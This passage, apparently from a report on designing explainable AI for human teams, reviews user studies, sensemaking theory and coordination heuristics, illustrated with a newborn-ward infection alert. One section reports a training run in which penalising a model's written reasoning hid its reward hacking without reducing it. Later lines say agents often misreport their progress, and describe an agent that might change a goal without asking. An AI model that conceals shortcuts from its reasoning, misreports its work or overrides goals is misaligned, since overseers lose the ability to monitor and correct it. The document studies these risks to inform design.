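### Starting from the person or from the agent

SAFE-AI overlaps with SAT, the model of agent transparency by Chen and colleagues. Sanneman and Shah move the agent's goals from level 1 to level 2, because goals help explain actions, and add what-if cases to level 3.

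The two frameworks differ more in where a designer begins. SAT starts from attributes of the agent, such as its plan, constraints and predicted outcomes, so a designer could fill in much of the list before knowing who will use the system. SAFE-AI starts from a goal-directed task analysis of each person's job. The rover's engineer and scientist would both see the planned science activities, but each would also get information that the other doesn't need.

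According to Sanneman and Shah, SAT would cover much of the rover's planning but miss some information about its image recognition, such as how sensitive a result is to particular features of a rock. They see the two frameworks as complementary. A design team could use SAT to list what the agent can report, then use the task analysis to shorten the list and find what is missing from it.

### Two experiments in Minecraft

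Sanneman and Shah proposed SAFE-AI without testing it on users. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested related ideas in the computer game Minecraft, where a person and a software helper had to build a house. The helper collected materials and made some of the parts, but only the person could build. The helper chose its actions with small decision trees, which are diagrams of tests whose branches end in actions.

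In the first experiment, 48 people watched three games of about ten minutes each. In one they got no explanation, in another a short phrase giving the helper's current decision, and in the third the helper's whole decision tree with the active branch highlighted. The researchers stopped each game every two minutes and asked SAGAT-style questions. For the level 3 questions, people had to predict what the helper would do with changed inputs and which inputs would lead it to do something useful.

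| Awareness, compared with no explanation | Short phrase | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Level 2 | Better | Better |
| Level 3 | No significant difference | Better |

People could already see the helper's screen, which is probably why neither explanation improved level 1. The level 3 result supports Sanneman and Shah's view that understanding a system's current behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do.

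The results also show that an explanation at one level can improve awareness at another. By SAFE-AI's definitions, a phrase that names a decision is a level 1 explanation, yet it improved level 2 awareness. A design team therefore can't assume that operators understand a system just because the screen shows reasons for its decisions.

In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft played the game themselves. Each built the house alone, then three times with the helper, once for each kind of explanation. Paleja and colleagues timed each build and, because the solo times fell into two clusters, classed 17 players as experts and 13 as novices.

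Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the decision tree. The tree gave them no significant benefit. Experts took longer with explanations than without. Half of the players also saw the helper's estimate of what they were doing, and the experts among them were slower than experts who didn't see it. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already predict the helper well enough that reading about it took more time than it saved.

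That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The groups were small, the researchers formed them after looking at the data, and the experts' slowdown was only just statistically significant. Paleja and colleagues also measured awareness and performance in separate experiments, because they thought the pauses would disrupt play. Nobody knows whether the experts who slowed down had become better at predicting the helper.

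The decision tree didn't speed up novices, and explanations slowed experts down. Players still rated the helper with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the helper with no explanation, so a supplier who relied on those ratings would have chosen the tree.

A ward could show a short phrase with each alert and keep the fuller account for training, when reading it doesn't delay treatment. However, Sanneman and Shah cite a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which the completeness of an explanation improved accuracy and trust more than its brevity did.

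### Explanations in automated cars

In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) based their explanations partly on an early version of SAFE-AI. They showed 340 American drivers six short videos in which an automated car did something surprising. In one, the car stopped abruptly before a pedestrian came out from behind a bus.

A control group got no explanation. The other groups got explanations at level 1, at levels 1 and 2, or at all three levels, either as text alone or as text with a voice. The level 1 message about the pedestrian was "Running pedestrian detected". Level 2 added that the pedestrian intended to cross the street, and level 3 added "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian".

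| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Better with any explanation than with none, but no significant difference among the three levels; slightly better with a voice |
| Trust | Highest with explanations up to level 2 |
| Workload | Higher with explanations up to level 2 than with level 1 alone or no explanation |
| Satisfaction | With text alone, lowest for the level 3 explanations; adding a voice made people more satisfied with these |

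Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that the level 3 message was redundant because people could already foresee the danger from level 2. The wording may also have been at fault. The 90% figure seems to have been the risk if the car had not stopped, but a viewer could have taken it as a forecast that the car would hit someone. The message also left out what the car would do next. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against level 3 explanations in general.

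The participants did not drive, take over from the car or have any other task. Each surprising manoeuvre was also justified, so the higher trust does not show that explanations would help people distrust a car that was wrong.

An earlier experiment by Koo and colleagues, which Avetisyan and colleagues summarise, did measure driving. An automated car took control and braked to avoid an obstacle. Drivers who learned only what the car was doing drove worse, because they tried to take back control without understanding why the car had braked. Those who also learned the reason drove most safely, though with the highest workload. If these results apply elsewhere, a level 1 explanation alone can do harm when the operator is able to intervene.

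### Explanation as the user's own work

So far, explanation has meant something a system supplies. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller, Gary Klein and Jordan Litman, 2018) puts more emphasis on what the user does with it. Whether a text or diagram explains anything depends on what the user already knows and is trying to find out. Users ask questions, try out cases and explain the system to themselves. This approach resembles macrocognition's account of sensemaking.

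A forward simulation can let the nurse test predictions about the system, which a written explanation does not. Before running the simulation, the nurse could guess how much the estimate would fall if the patient's temperature were normal, then compare the guess with the result. A wrong guess exposes a gap in the nurse's mental model of the system.

Hoffman and colleagues propose measuring several things, because an explanation can succeed on one and fail on another. The examples and the last column below are illustrative.

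| What to measure | How a ward could measure it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation quality | Independent reviewers judge the explanations against a checklist | Nurses may not understand what the reviewers approved |
| Satisfaction | Nurses rate the explanations after using them | A satisfied nurse may have misunderstood |
| Mental model | Nurses describe how the system works and predict its output for new cases | Nurses may not use what they know during a busy shift |
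| Trust | Nurses rate their trust repeatedly, and the testers compare the ratings with the system's reliability | Nurses may not act as their ratings suggest |
| Joint performance | Testers count the right and wrong decisions that nurses make with the system | A good result does not show whether the explanation helped |

They would also measure curiosity, since a user who has no questions is unlikely to do much explaining.

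The driving study used a version of their satisfaction scale. One item asked whether the explanation let people judge when to trust the car. Like other self-ratings, a high score shows only that people believe it did.

Of these measures, the prediction task most directly tests whether an operator can predict the system, but the cases should include some that the system gets wrong. Suppose a nurse looks at readings from 20 babies and predicts whether the system would send an alert for each. If the system is right about all 20, a nurse who is good at recognising infections will score well without knowing anything about the software. If it is wrong about 8 of them, a nurse who assumes that it is always right can score at most 12. The predictions for those 8 babies show whether the nurse knows the system's weaknesses.

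### Is the stated reason the real one?

An explanation can also mislead if the reason it gives is not the one that produced the output. The Minecraft helper's decision tree could not mislead in this way, because the tree was the rule the helper followed. LIME only approximates the model's behavior, so its explanations carry this risk. Sanneman and Shah point out that a system may be good at its task but worse at explaining its outputs, and they want users to know how reliable it is at both.

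Language models make the problem harder because many write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text reads like a record of how they reached the answer. But training can change what a model writes without a corresponding change in what it does.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run where a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. The model wrote about reward hacking less often but did not do it less often.

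Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). At the start of training, the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them. By the end, the share was 36.4%. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, then the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled:

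(0.364 × 1.26) / 0.112 ≈ 4.1.

Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought that it was improving.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. However, Google was analysing a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so 36.4% is not an estimate for a model that a hospital might buy. The model also still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. Written reasoning is therefore worth reading for signs of trouble, but finding no signs is poor evidence that there is no trouble.

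A supplier could unintentionally create a similar pressure by training a model on nurses' ratings of its explanations. The model might learn to give reasons that nurses find convincing, whether or not they are the real reasons for its output. Google's run did not test this, but a buyer should still ask whether any reward or penalty in training depended on the text that operators will read.

The design team can test stated reasons by changing the inputs. If an alert lists pauses in breathing as its main reason, the team removes the pauses from the data and runs the system again. An unchanged estimate suggests the stated reason was wrong, although the other signs may have been enough to produce the same estimate. The team should also change inputs the explanation leaves out. For example, the estimate may rise whenever a doctor has ordered a blood test, even though the explanations list only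 the baby's vital signs.

The same kind of rerun is useful to the nurse at the bedside. It shows what the system does with a different patient temperature, even if the system's written reasons are wrong. But a language model can give different answers to the same input, so the software would have to run each version of the input several times and show how much the results vary.

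## Helping the operator question the diagnosis and change the plan

A nurse may know how an infection-alert system works and still blame a warm incubator for a fever that an infection is causing. To help people catch such mistakes, a designer needs to know how they settle on an explanation and what makes them give it up.

The data-frame theory describes sensemaking, the process by which people reach situation awareness, including how they question a diagnosis and change a plan. A frame is the story, map or diagnosis that a person uses to connect the data of a situation. Gary Klein's company developed the theory for the US Army between 2001 and 2004, and Klein, Moon and Hoffman set it out in a 2006 journal article, *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*.

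According to the theory, people fit data into a frame and also fit a frame to the data. The frame affects which data they look for. For example, a nurse who thinks a baby is overheated checks the incubator and may not ask about feeding. People can also use data to test the frame, because it creates expectations that can fail. The first one or two striking facts serve as anchors, suggesting the initial frame, which then guides the search for other data.

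Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *FOCUS*, their report to the Army, list six things people do with a frame:

- elaborate it, by adding data and filling gaps
- question it, when something does not fit
- preserve it, by explaining the misfit away or deciding that the data are wrong
- compare it with a rival
- seek a new one, when the old one has failed
- replace it

People do these in no fixed order, and often they never get past elaborating.

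### A pilot who was lost

Phillips and Battaglia (2003), in *Instructional Methods for Training Sensemaking Skills*, describe a student pilot, Joe, who misdiagnosed his position. Joe was flying alone across Ohio to an airport about 45 minutes to the south. His frame was his flight plan, and he elaborated it by matching each town and runway below him to his map.

The first town looked too large, and he assumed it had grown since someone drew the map. The first runway was 20 or 30 degrees off, which didn't bother him. After half an hour he passed another town that looked wrong and a runway more than 45 degrees off, and he began to question the frame. He checked his instruments, which showed him on course, so he kept the frame. Then he noticed trees. His route should have been flat, and he knew that farmers had cleared the flat land in Ohio, so he might have drifted east towards higher ground.

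He was still unsure when he reached the Ohio River. Its bends and smokestacks did not match the map at all, and he could not explain that away. He looked for a new frame, used the river as an anchor, and worked out that he was 30 to 40 miles too far east. His directional gyroscope was off by about 20 degrees.

Joe never compared two frames, but Phillips and Battaglia report that neonatal nurses often do. The nurses gather evidence that a baby is progressing well and, at the same time, evidence that it has an infection.

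Each of Joe's early excuses was reasonable by itself, but he dealt with the odd sights one at a time when he needed to weigh them together. Suppose that before take-off the odds of getting lost were 1 to 100, and that each of the four sights was three times as likely if he was lost as if he was on course. One sight raises the probability that he is lost to only about 3%. All four multiply the odds by 3⁴ = 81, which raises the probability to about 45%. This assumes that the sights are independent, which may not hold, because an old map could have explained both towns.

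He also checked his frame against the instruments that had produced it. An operator who checks an AI system's diagnosis by reading the system's own evidence does much the same thing. The river was useful as a check because it did not depend on the gyroscope.

### Too few diagnoses, or too many

Fixation means holding on to a wrong frame despite contrary evidence, and experienced people do it too. In the computer-based study *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents*, 63% of subjects made fixation errors or failed to revise a plan when the cues did not fit it.

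Making people consider more diagnoses, the obvious remedy, can also fail. *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2007) draws on Rudolph's study of 39 trainee anaesthetists in a mock operating room. Their patient, a 29-year-old woman who needed her appendix out, was getting too little air. Several diagnoses looked plausible, but the evidence contradicted all except one, a mucus plug partly blocking the breathing tube.

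Some trainees stalled because they could not form any diagnosis. Others fixated on one and repeated the same treatment. A third group, whom Rudolph called vagabonds, thought of many diagnoses but rarely carried out more than one treatment or test for any of them, so they could not tell which was right. The trainees who did well took a plausible diagnosis, worked through the standard steps for it, and moved on to another diagnosis when those steps failed.

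So a longer list of diagnoses is not enough. The operator also needs a way to rule some of them out.

Experience seems to help people question details that do not fit. Sieck and colleagues gave participants a true story from Kosovo, where American peacekeepers had gradually withdrawn the armoured escort from a bus for Serb students. Ridership fell from at least 60 a day to 10. Only 10% of laypeople and 4% of trained novices asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with 23% of officers with field experience and 50% of experts. The groups were small, and asking the question did not lead people to the answer. The students' mothers had forbidden them to ride, and only three participants suggested anything similar.

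General advice to keep an open mind may not help novices much. Phillips and Battaglia report that when Marine lieutenants trained with simulated ambushes, only highly specific knowledge about ambushes carried over to new scenarios. A display therefore has to raise doubts specific to the current patient and diagnosis.

### What the display has to keep open

The theory and these cases suggest five requirements. The examples are invented.

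| Requirement | Example on the newborn ward |
|---|---|
| Keep anomalies visible until someone explains them | "Temperature still rising 30 minutes after incubator corrected" stays on the screen beside earlier misfits |
| Show evidence against the leading diagnosis | Under "infection", the display lists normal breathing and normal feeding |
| Keep rivals available | "Overheating" remains on the list after the staff start treating an infection |
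| Let the operator enter a hypothesis | The nurse enters "drug reaction" and sees which readings fit it |
| Name a check that would separate the rivals | "Repeat temperature at 14:30", with a record of whether anyone has done it |

The software should work out which readings to expect under each diagnosis and list as anomalies those that contradict the leading diagnosis. If it listed every unusual reading, the list would soon be too long to use. A normal temperature can be an anomaly if the leading diagnosis implies a fever.

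The fourth requirement is hard to meet if the model was never trained on drug reactions, because it then has no basis for assessing the nurse's suggestion. The display should show this and keep the suggestion on the list. Otherwise the software may treat a hypothesis it cannot assess as one that the evidence has ruled out.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

A single recommendation makes most of these requirements harder to meet. Operators who see it before forming their own view can anchor on it and then look for data that fit it. The usual explanation adds to the problem because it gives reasons for the recommended answer and against the others. In the vehicle experiments, people who saw more of the system's reasoning agreed with it more often.

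*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes an alternative called evaluative AI. The software narrows the options to a manageable set and gives evidence for and against any option the operator chooses to examine, including one it rates as unlikely. The operator makes the judgement.

Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible diagnoses without ranking them. If a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool shows that the lesion's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that produces this kind of evidence from images of skin lesions.

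Miller compares the usual software to a friend called Bluster, who always announces an answer and defends it, and compares evaluative AI to Prudence, who asks what you are thinking and then criticises it. Only three of more than 100 people at one of Miller's talks preferred Bluster, but that is a poor guide to what people would choose at work. Miller also cites experiments in which people least liked the designs that made them think hardest.

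The proposal is only for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore.

### Data and frames as functions

Miller did not specify how the software should respond when the operator disagrees with its evidence. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Zheng, Miller and colleagues, 2025) answers this by writing the data-frame theory as three functions that a person and an AI system can both influence. It calls data "evidence" and frames "hypotheses".

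At time *t*, an extraction function turns raw information *I* into evidence, *Eₜ* = *fₜ*(*I*). A retrieval function picks the hypotheses worth considering, *Hₜ* = *rₜ*(*Eₜ*). A scoring function *s*(*Eₜ*, *h*) then gives each hypothesis *h* a number from 0 to 1 for how well it explains the evidence. If the best score reaches a threshold *δ*, the search ends with that hypothesis. If

max *s*(*Eₜ*, *h*) < *δ*,

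the person or the software looks for more evidence, more hypotheses or both, and scores them again.

Suppose the threshold *δ* is 0.7 on the newborn ward. A baby has a fever and a fast heart rate, and the incubator is too warm. Overheating scores 0.75 and infection 0.55, so the nurse accepts overheating as the diagnosis and corrects the incubator. Half an hour later the baby's temperature is still rising. Overheating drops to 0.30 and infection rises to 0.65. Neither reaches the threshold, so the nurse needs a blood test, another candidate diagnosis, or both.

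In the example, the search had already ended when overheating reached 0.75, so a system that followed the rule literally would have stopped scoring hypotheses by then. The system has to keep scoring them after the operator accepts a diagnosis. The rule also accepts the best hypothesis even if it scores only slightly higher than the next, so a designer might add a minimum margin between the two.

Zheng and colleagues built a skin-cancer prototype in which the doctor can change the result of each function. The model first identifies seven kinds of visual feature that dermatologists use, such as streaks, and bases its diagnosis on them. A heatmap shows where in the image the model found each one.

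- **Extraction:** the doctor can correct a feature or mark a suspicious region, and the software suggests what that region might show.
- **Retrieval:** the software offers a set of likely diagnoses, and the doctor can drag in others. In their example, melanoma joins the set after the doctor corrects a feature.
- **Scoring:** each diagnosis appears with the features for and against it. Blue points mark those the doctor has confirmed and grey points those nobody has checked. The doctor can move a feature from one side to the other.

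This gives doctors a better option than simply accepting or rejecting a doubtful output. But it also lets them use the software to preserve a wrong frame. A doctor who is sure that a mole is harmless could "correct" the feature that suggests melanoma, and the software would then classify the mole as harmless. The display should keep the original reading and its result beside the edited ones, as it should when a nurse disputes a heart signal. Zheng and colleagues had not yet tested the prototype with dermatologists.

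### What the user studies found

Three experiments have compared support of this kind with recommendations. All of them used members of the public.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, had 302 people judge whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without the prediction. The evidence came as weights. The weight of a feature *x* for a hypothesis *h* is

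log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)],

which is the logarithm of the kind of ratio used above for Joe's odd sights. It is positive if the feature supports the hypothesis and negative if it counts against it, and the weights add up.

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) had 375 people in Germany estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. People in the evaluative group had to press buttons to see the evidence for and against.

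In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some sets contained misleading words.

| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz | Benk and Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the AI was right | 50% | 75% | 70% |
| Accuracy with hypothesis-based support | Better (Brier score 0.27, against 0.29 with recommendations) | No significant difference (0.23, against 0.17 with recommendations alone) | No significant difference |
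| Time with hypothesis-based support | 18.1 minutes for the whole task | 52 seconds per decision | 48.5 seconds per decision |
| Time with recommendations | 17.9 minutes for the whole task | 41 seconds per decision | 28.9 seconds per decision |

A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a person states and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. On a yes-or-no question, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Kornowicz's evaluative group did only slightly better than that and had the worst average of the five groups, although the differences could be due to chance.

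The only clear gain in accuracy comes from the experiment in which the AI was wrong half the time. People who saw its predictions followed 74% of the wrong ones, while those who saw only the evidence gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. But when the AI was right, the people who saw only the evidence were also more likely to give a different answer, 24% of the time instead of 18%.

Benk and Miller found that people who received recommendations needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present, whether or not the recommendation came with an explanation or with tools for exploring alternatives. People who had only the tools kept roughly the same standard as those with no AI. They call the shift a hidden bias because overall accuracy did not reveal it. It is good evidence that a recommendation can change how people judge the task. Whether the change does harm depends on the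 job. In this study, people without AI were reluctant to say that a theme was present, so the recommendations may have moved people closer to a sensible standard.

None of this evidence tests the data-frame theory with experienced people, where it should work best. The theory came from studies of such people, who can bring their own hypotheses and notice things the software has missed, while someone guessing a stranger's income has much less to add.

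### More work, and sometimes worse results

Miller expected the objection that evaluative AI makes people work harder. Decisions took about a quarter longer than with recommendations alone in Kornowicz's experiment and two thirds longer in Benk and Miller's. Much of the extra time seems to go to reading evidence, since the group in Kornowicz's experiment that saw a recommendation with all the evidence took 57 seconds, slightly longer than the evaluative group. People in the evaluative group did not report a higher mental load. Miller replies that getting people to think requires the extra effort, and that the effort is worthwhile for only some decisions.

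People may also skip the evidence. Only 57 of the 91 people in Kornowicz's evaluative group opened all of it. The simplest remedy is to show the strongest evidence against the operator's current diagnosis without requiring a click.

A more serious objection is that withholding a recommendation wastes it when the machine is simply better than the person. The results from Le and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when that happens. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the model is right, and suppose that everyone who departs from a wrong prediction finds the right answer. The share of correct decisions would then be

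with recommendations: 0.822*p* + 0.261(1 − *p*)

with evidence only: 0.756*p* + 0.467(1 − *p*).

People do better with the evidence when *p* is below about 0.76 and better with the recommendation when it is above that. The true crossing point is probably lower, because a person choosing among three prices can reject a wrong answer and pick another wrong one. If the model were right 95% of the time, people would be right about 79% of the time with recommendations and 74% with evidence, so the model alone would do better than either group. People would presumably rely more on a model they knew to be that good, so these figures show only the direction of the problem.

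One reply is that accuracy is the wrong target if a few mistakes cause most of the harm. Miller also suggests a compromise in which the operator chooses first and the software intervenes only if its recommendation differs strongly from that choice. The operator then sees a recommendation only when it could change the outcome. This has a drawback with experts, however. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who formed their own opinion first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even when the AI was more accurate.

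The hardest objection to answer is that the evidence comes from the same model as the recommendation. For one house in the study by Le and colleagues, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and every participant chose medium. The correct answer was high. Removing the recommendation had not protected them from the model's error. As with Joe's gyroscope, the operator needs information that does not depend on the faulty source, so the display should separate what the staff observed from what the model inferred.

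For the newborn ward, a sensible design would keep the alert, because a missed infection is so dangerous, but change its message. "This baby's condition has changed, and either infection or overheating could explain it" brings the nurse to the cot as quickly as "infection likely" while leaving the diagnosis open.

### When the goal changes

A new diagnosis often makes the current plan wrong, and sometimes the goal as well. Klein calls the way people handle this flexecution, from "flexible execution". Hoffman explains in *An Integrated Model of Macrocognitive Work and Trust in Automation* that people in complex work clarify and change their goals while they pursue them. The model applies the loops of the data-frame theory to action. Flach, Feufel and colleagues (2017) similarly describe practical decisions in *Decisionmaking in practice* as continuing problem solving with feedback, whereas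 older models treat each decision as a separate choice.

Classical planning software searches for a sequence of actions that provably reaches a stated goal. It needs a complete model of the domain in advance, including how much each goal is worth. It can replan a route when a road closes, but it can't detect that the journey should no longer happen.

Suppose software plans to move a baby to another hospital for surgery. The ambulance leaves at 14:00 and the drive takes 90 minutes. At noon the baby needs more oxygen. The software's goal is still surgery today, so it proposes an earlier ambulance. The doctor thinks the baby should stay until its breathing is stable, even if surgery has to wait until tomorrow. To help the doctor change the plan, the software has to show more than the list of steps.

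| What the planner must expose | Example |
|---|---|
| The goal and its limits | Surgery today, provided the baby is stable enough to travel |
| Assumptions | The baby's need for oxygen stays the same; the other hospital keeps a bed free |
| Triggers for revision | The need for oxygen rises; nobody has confirmed the bed by 13:30 |
| The cost of switching | Before 14:00, a phone call; at 14:30, a 30-minute drive back |

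The system should link each assumption to the steps that depend on it. For example, if surgery moves to tomorrow, the ambulance booking no longer works, but the blood tests may still be useful.

The effort of switching plans changes as the current plan proceeds. By 14:45 the ambulance is halfway, and turning back takes as long as going on. The display should therefore show when an easy alternative is about to disappear. It should count only the time and effort still ahead, because the hours already spent arranging the transfer can't be recovered whatever the doctor decides, and showing them could make people cling to the plan.

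The opposite risk is that triggers reopen the plan at every small rise in oxygen and the staff, like Rudolph's vagabonds, finish nothing. The design team should set each trigger at a point where a different action would make sense. Triggers also cover only the failures someone foresaw, so the doctor must be able to challenge the goal even when no trigger has fired.

There is much less evidence for flexecution than there is about diagnosis. Hoffman reanalysed records of how expert weather forecasters reasoned and found cases where they made major changes to their plans because they had good reason to mistrust their technology. These cases support the description of how experts work, but they do not show that a planner with these features would produce better results.

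Language-model agents can plan from a loose instruction, without the complete model that classical planners needed. They can also reinterpret the instruction as they go. An agent that replaced "surgery today" with "surgery when convenient" without asking would be overriding the doctor's decision. It should propose the new goal, show which assumption failed, and wait for the doctor's approval before it cancels the ambulance.

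## Timing messages, sharing the picture and handing over

If the doctor approves the new plan and the surgery moves to tomorrow, the ambulance crew may still set out at 14:00 and the nurse may still be preparing the baby for the journey. Coordination, one of the macrocognitive functions, means fitting together what several people and machines do as the situation changes.

### What joint work depends on

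*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes a conversation between two anaesthetists during brain surgery. The senior one had left to check on another patient, came back, looked at the monitors and said "Nice and tachycardic", meaning that the heart was beating fast. The junior one replied that this was "better than nice and bradycardic", or slow. From this reply, the senior anaesthetist knew that the heart had slowed down and that the treatment had then made it beat too fast.

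They could be this brief because they shared so much common ground, which has three parts: what people bring to the job, what has happened so far, and the current state of the work. The senior anaesthetist lacked only the second. A decision-support system that receives only monitor readings has the same gap whenever staff do something that no sensor records.

People who work together must also be able to predict each other well enough to plan, and to redirect each other when priorities change. Klein and his co-authors call these mutual predictability and directability. Both depend on a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to cooperate, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. For example, Bob might follow Alice's car home from a party because he doesn't know the way. If he isn't sure that she agreed to lead him, he may see her turn down several side streets,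 decide that she is lost and drive off, leaving Alice to circle back and look for him.

*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) requires only that people can see what a machine is doing and will do next, and that they can redirect it. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) gives a longer list of requirements. The tests below are illustrative, and a real ward would choose its own limits.

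| Challenge for the system | What a tester could check |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep to the Basic Compact and maintain common ground | After someone disconnects a monitor, the nurse learns within a minute that the system has stopped assessing that baby |
| 2. Model what others are doing | Once a doctor has started treatment, the system stops asking for a doctor |
| 3. Be predictable | Nurses can say when the system will repeat an unanswered alert |
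| 4. Be directable | A nurse can pass a baby's alerts to a colleague in ten seconds |
| 5. Make status and intentions obvious | Nurses can tell from the main screen which babies the system is assessing |
| 6. Interpret other people's signals | After a nurse presses "emergency", routine messages wait |
| 7. Negotiate goals | A proposed new goal changes nothing until the doctor accepts it |
| 8. Plan collaboratively | When the doctor changes one step, the software keeps the steps that don't depend on it |
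| 9. Help manage attention | Nurses answer every urgent message within two minutes during a busy simulated shift |
| 10. Keep the cost of coordination down | Nurses spend at most three minutes an hour on the system's messages |

In 2004, Klein, Woods and colleagues thought that no foreseeable automation could fully enter into a Basic Compact. Language-model agents have made some of the challenges easier, since a doctor can now discuss a goal with an agent in ordinary language. The fifth challenge is still hard because agents often misreport their own progress, so a tester should compare what the screen shows with the logs.

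The challenges can also conflict. Klein, Woods and colleagues point out that making a system more adaptable may make it less predictable. If the alert system adjusted to each nurse's habits, it might alert one nurse and not another about the same baby, and neither nurse could be sure what the absence of an alert meant.

### The current heuristics

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives a more recent list of fourteen rules of thumb, grouped by macrocognitive function.

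| Function | Heuristics |
|---|---|
| Detecting events | Identifiable and distinguishable signals; emergent patterns |
| Sensemaking | Display dimensions that match real-world complexity and uncertainty; data in context |
| Adapting | Minimum viable technology assertiveness; defer to people; modulating involvement in automated systems |
| Shifting perspective | Big picture and details; fluidly shifting across multiple perspectives |
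| Coordinating | Global explanations; local explanations; clarity in system modes and mode changes; predictable automation behaviour; conveying system anomaly and misalignment |

"Data in context" means showing a reading beside the information needed to interpret it. A marathon runner's resting heart rate can be low enough to keep setting off a hospital alarm. If the display also shows the runner's normal rate, staff can see that the alarm threshold is too high for this patient.

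"Minimum viable technology assertiveness" means interfering as little as the job allows. The scale runs from doing nothing, through displaying, highlighting, recommending, interrupting and blocking the user's work, to taking control. Jalaeian and colleagues count any software that filters information or draws an inference as at least moderately assertive. By that standard, an infection estimate is at least moderately assertive even when it appears in small type in a corner of the screen.

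"Conveying system anomaly and misalignment" deals with errors the software cannot detect. Mud on a self-driving car's sensors, for instance, may make a clear road look full of obstacles. The display should let people compare the software's assessment with actual conditions, so on the ward it could show the incubator's temperature beside the infection estimate, even though the system doesn't use that temperature.

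Jalaeian and colleagues drew the heuristics from 120 articles and revised them after two rounds of trials, the first with eight practitioners and the second with thirteen others. They say the list still needs empirical testing. In the second round, practitioners scored technologies from 1 to 5 on each heuristic. This takes little effort and can find faults in an early design, but a high score is only a reviewer's opinion, so designers still have to test the design with operators.

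### Who needs the same picture

Team awareness is the degree to which each member has the awareness their own job requires. Shared awareness is the degree to which members have the same awareness of what they both need to know. The National Academies take both definitions from Endsley's work.

Suppose a nurse needs 12 facts about a baby and a doctor needs 9, and 4 facts are on both lists, including how ill the baby is and when the doctor will arrive. The nurse and doctor need to agree only on those 4. If they disagree about when the doctor will arrive, the nurse may wait too long before calling someone else. It does no harm if the doctor is wrong about the time of the next feed, which only the nurse needs to know. Showing all 17 facts to both would give the nurse 5 more to read and the doctor 8 more, without improving either one's decisions.

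Two people can also share the same wrong picture, as when two pilots rely on the same mistaken speed marks. Testers should therefore score each person's answers against the truth before comparing the answers with each other.

The National Academies suggest displays with filters, so that people can look at information relevant to another role without having it on screen all the time. Sharing a screen does not guarantee that anyone has looked at it. During an Army exercise that Klein, Woods and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he phoned to ask.

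The National Academies treat "common ground" as another name for shared awareness, but Klein and colleagues say it is a process of testing, updating and repairing what people understand, not a state of having the same knowledge. A test of common ground therefore has to include a misunderstanding, to see whether the team finds and corrects it.

One experiment suggests that people rely less on an AI's advice when they can see the situation it concerns. In Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh's *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, 90 people decided whether a probe should land on Mars. Some saw only charts of the proposed trajectory, while others first saw the positions of satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry. Everyone made a decision, then saw the AI's advice and could change their mind.

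Those who saw only the charts typically agreed with the AI on 60% to 85% of their first decisions, compared with 80% to 95% for those who also saw the conditions. Final agreement averaged about 90% either way, so people who saw only the charts switched to the AI's answer more often. The AI was always right, so the experiment could not test whether seeing the conditions helps people reject wrong advice.

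### How much to send, and when

Sanneman and Shah distinguish the "local" load of one message from the "global" load of all the messages over a period. A message that takes 15 seconds to read adds little load on its own, but if the system sends six an hour for each of four babies, the nurse spends six minutes of every hour reading, plus the time it takes to pick up whatever the messages interrupted. A requirement should limit both the length of a message and the total during the busiest hour.

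Designers can send fewer messages by letting operators look up some information when they want it (pull) instead of sending it to them (push). Pull takes no attention until the operator looks, but it fails when the operator doesn't know there is anything to look for. A reasonable rule is to push a message only if waiting until the operator's next routine look would do harm. If a nurse checks the main screen every half hour, a change that needs action within ten minutes has to go to the nurse's phone, but a test result needed only for the evening round can wait on the screen.

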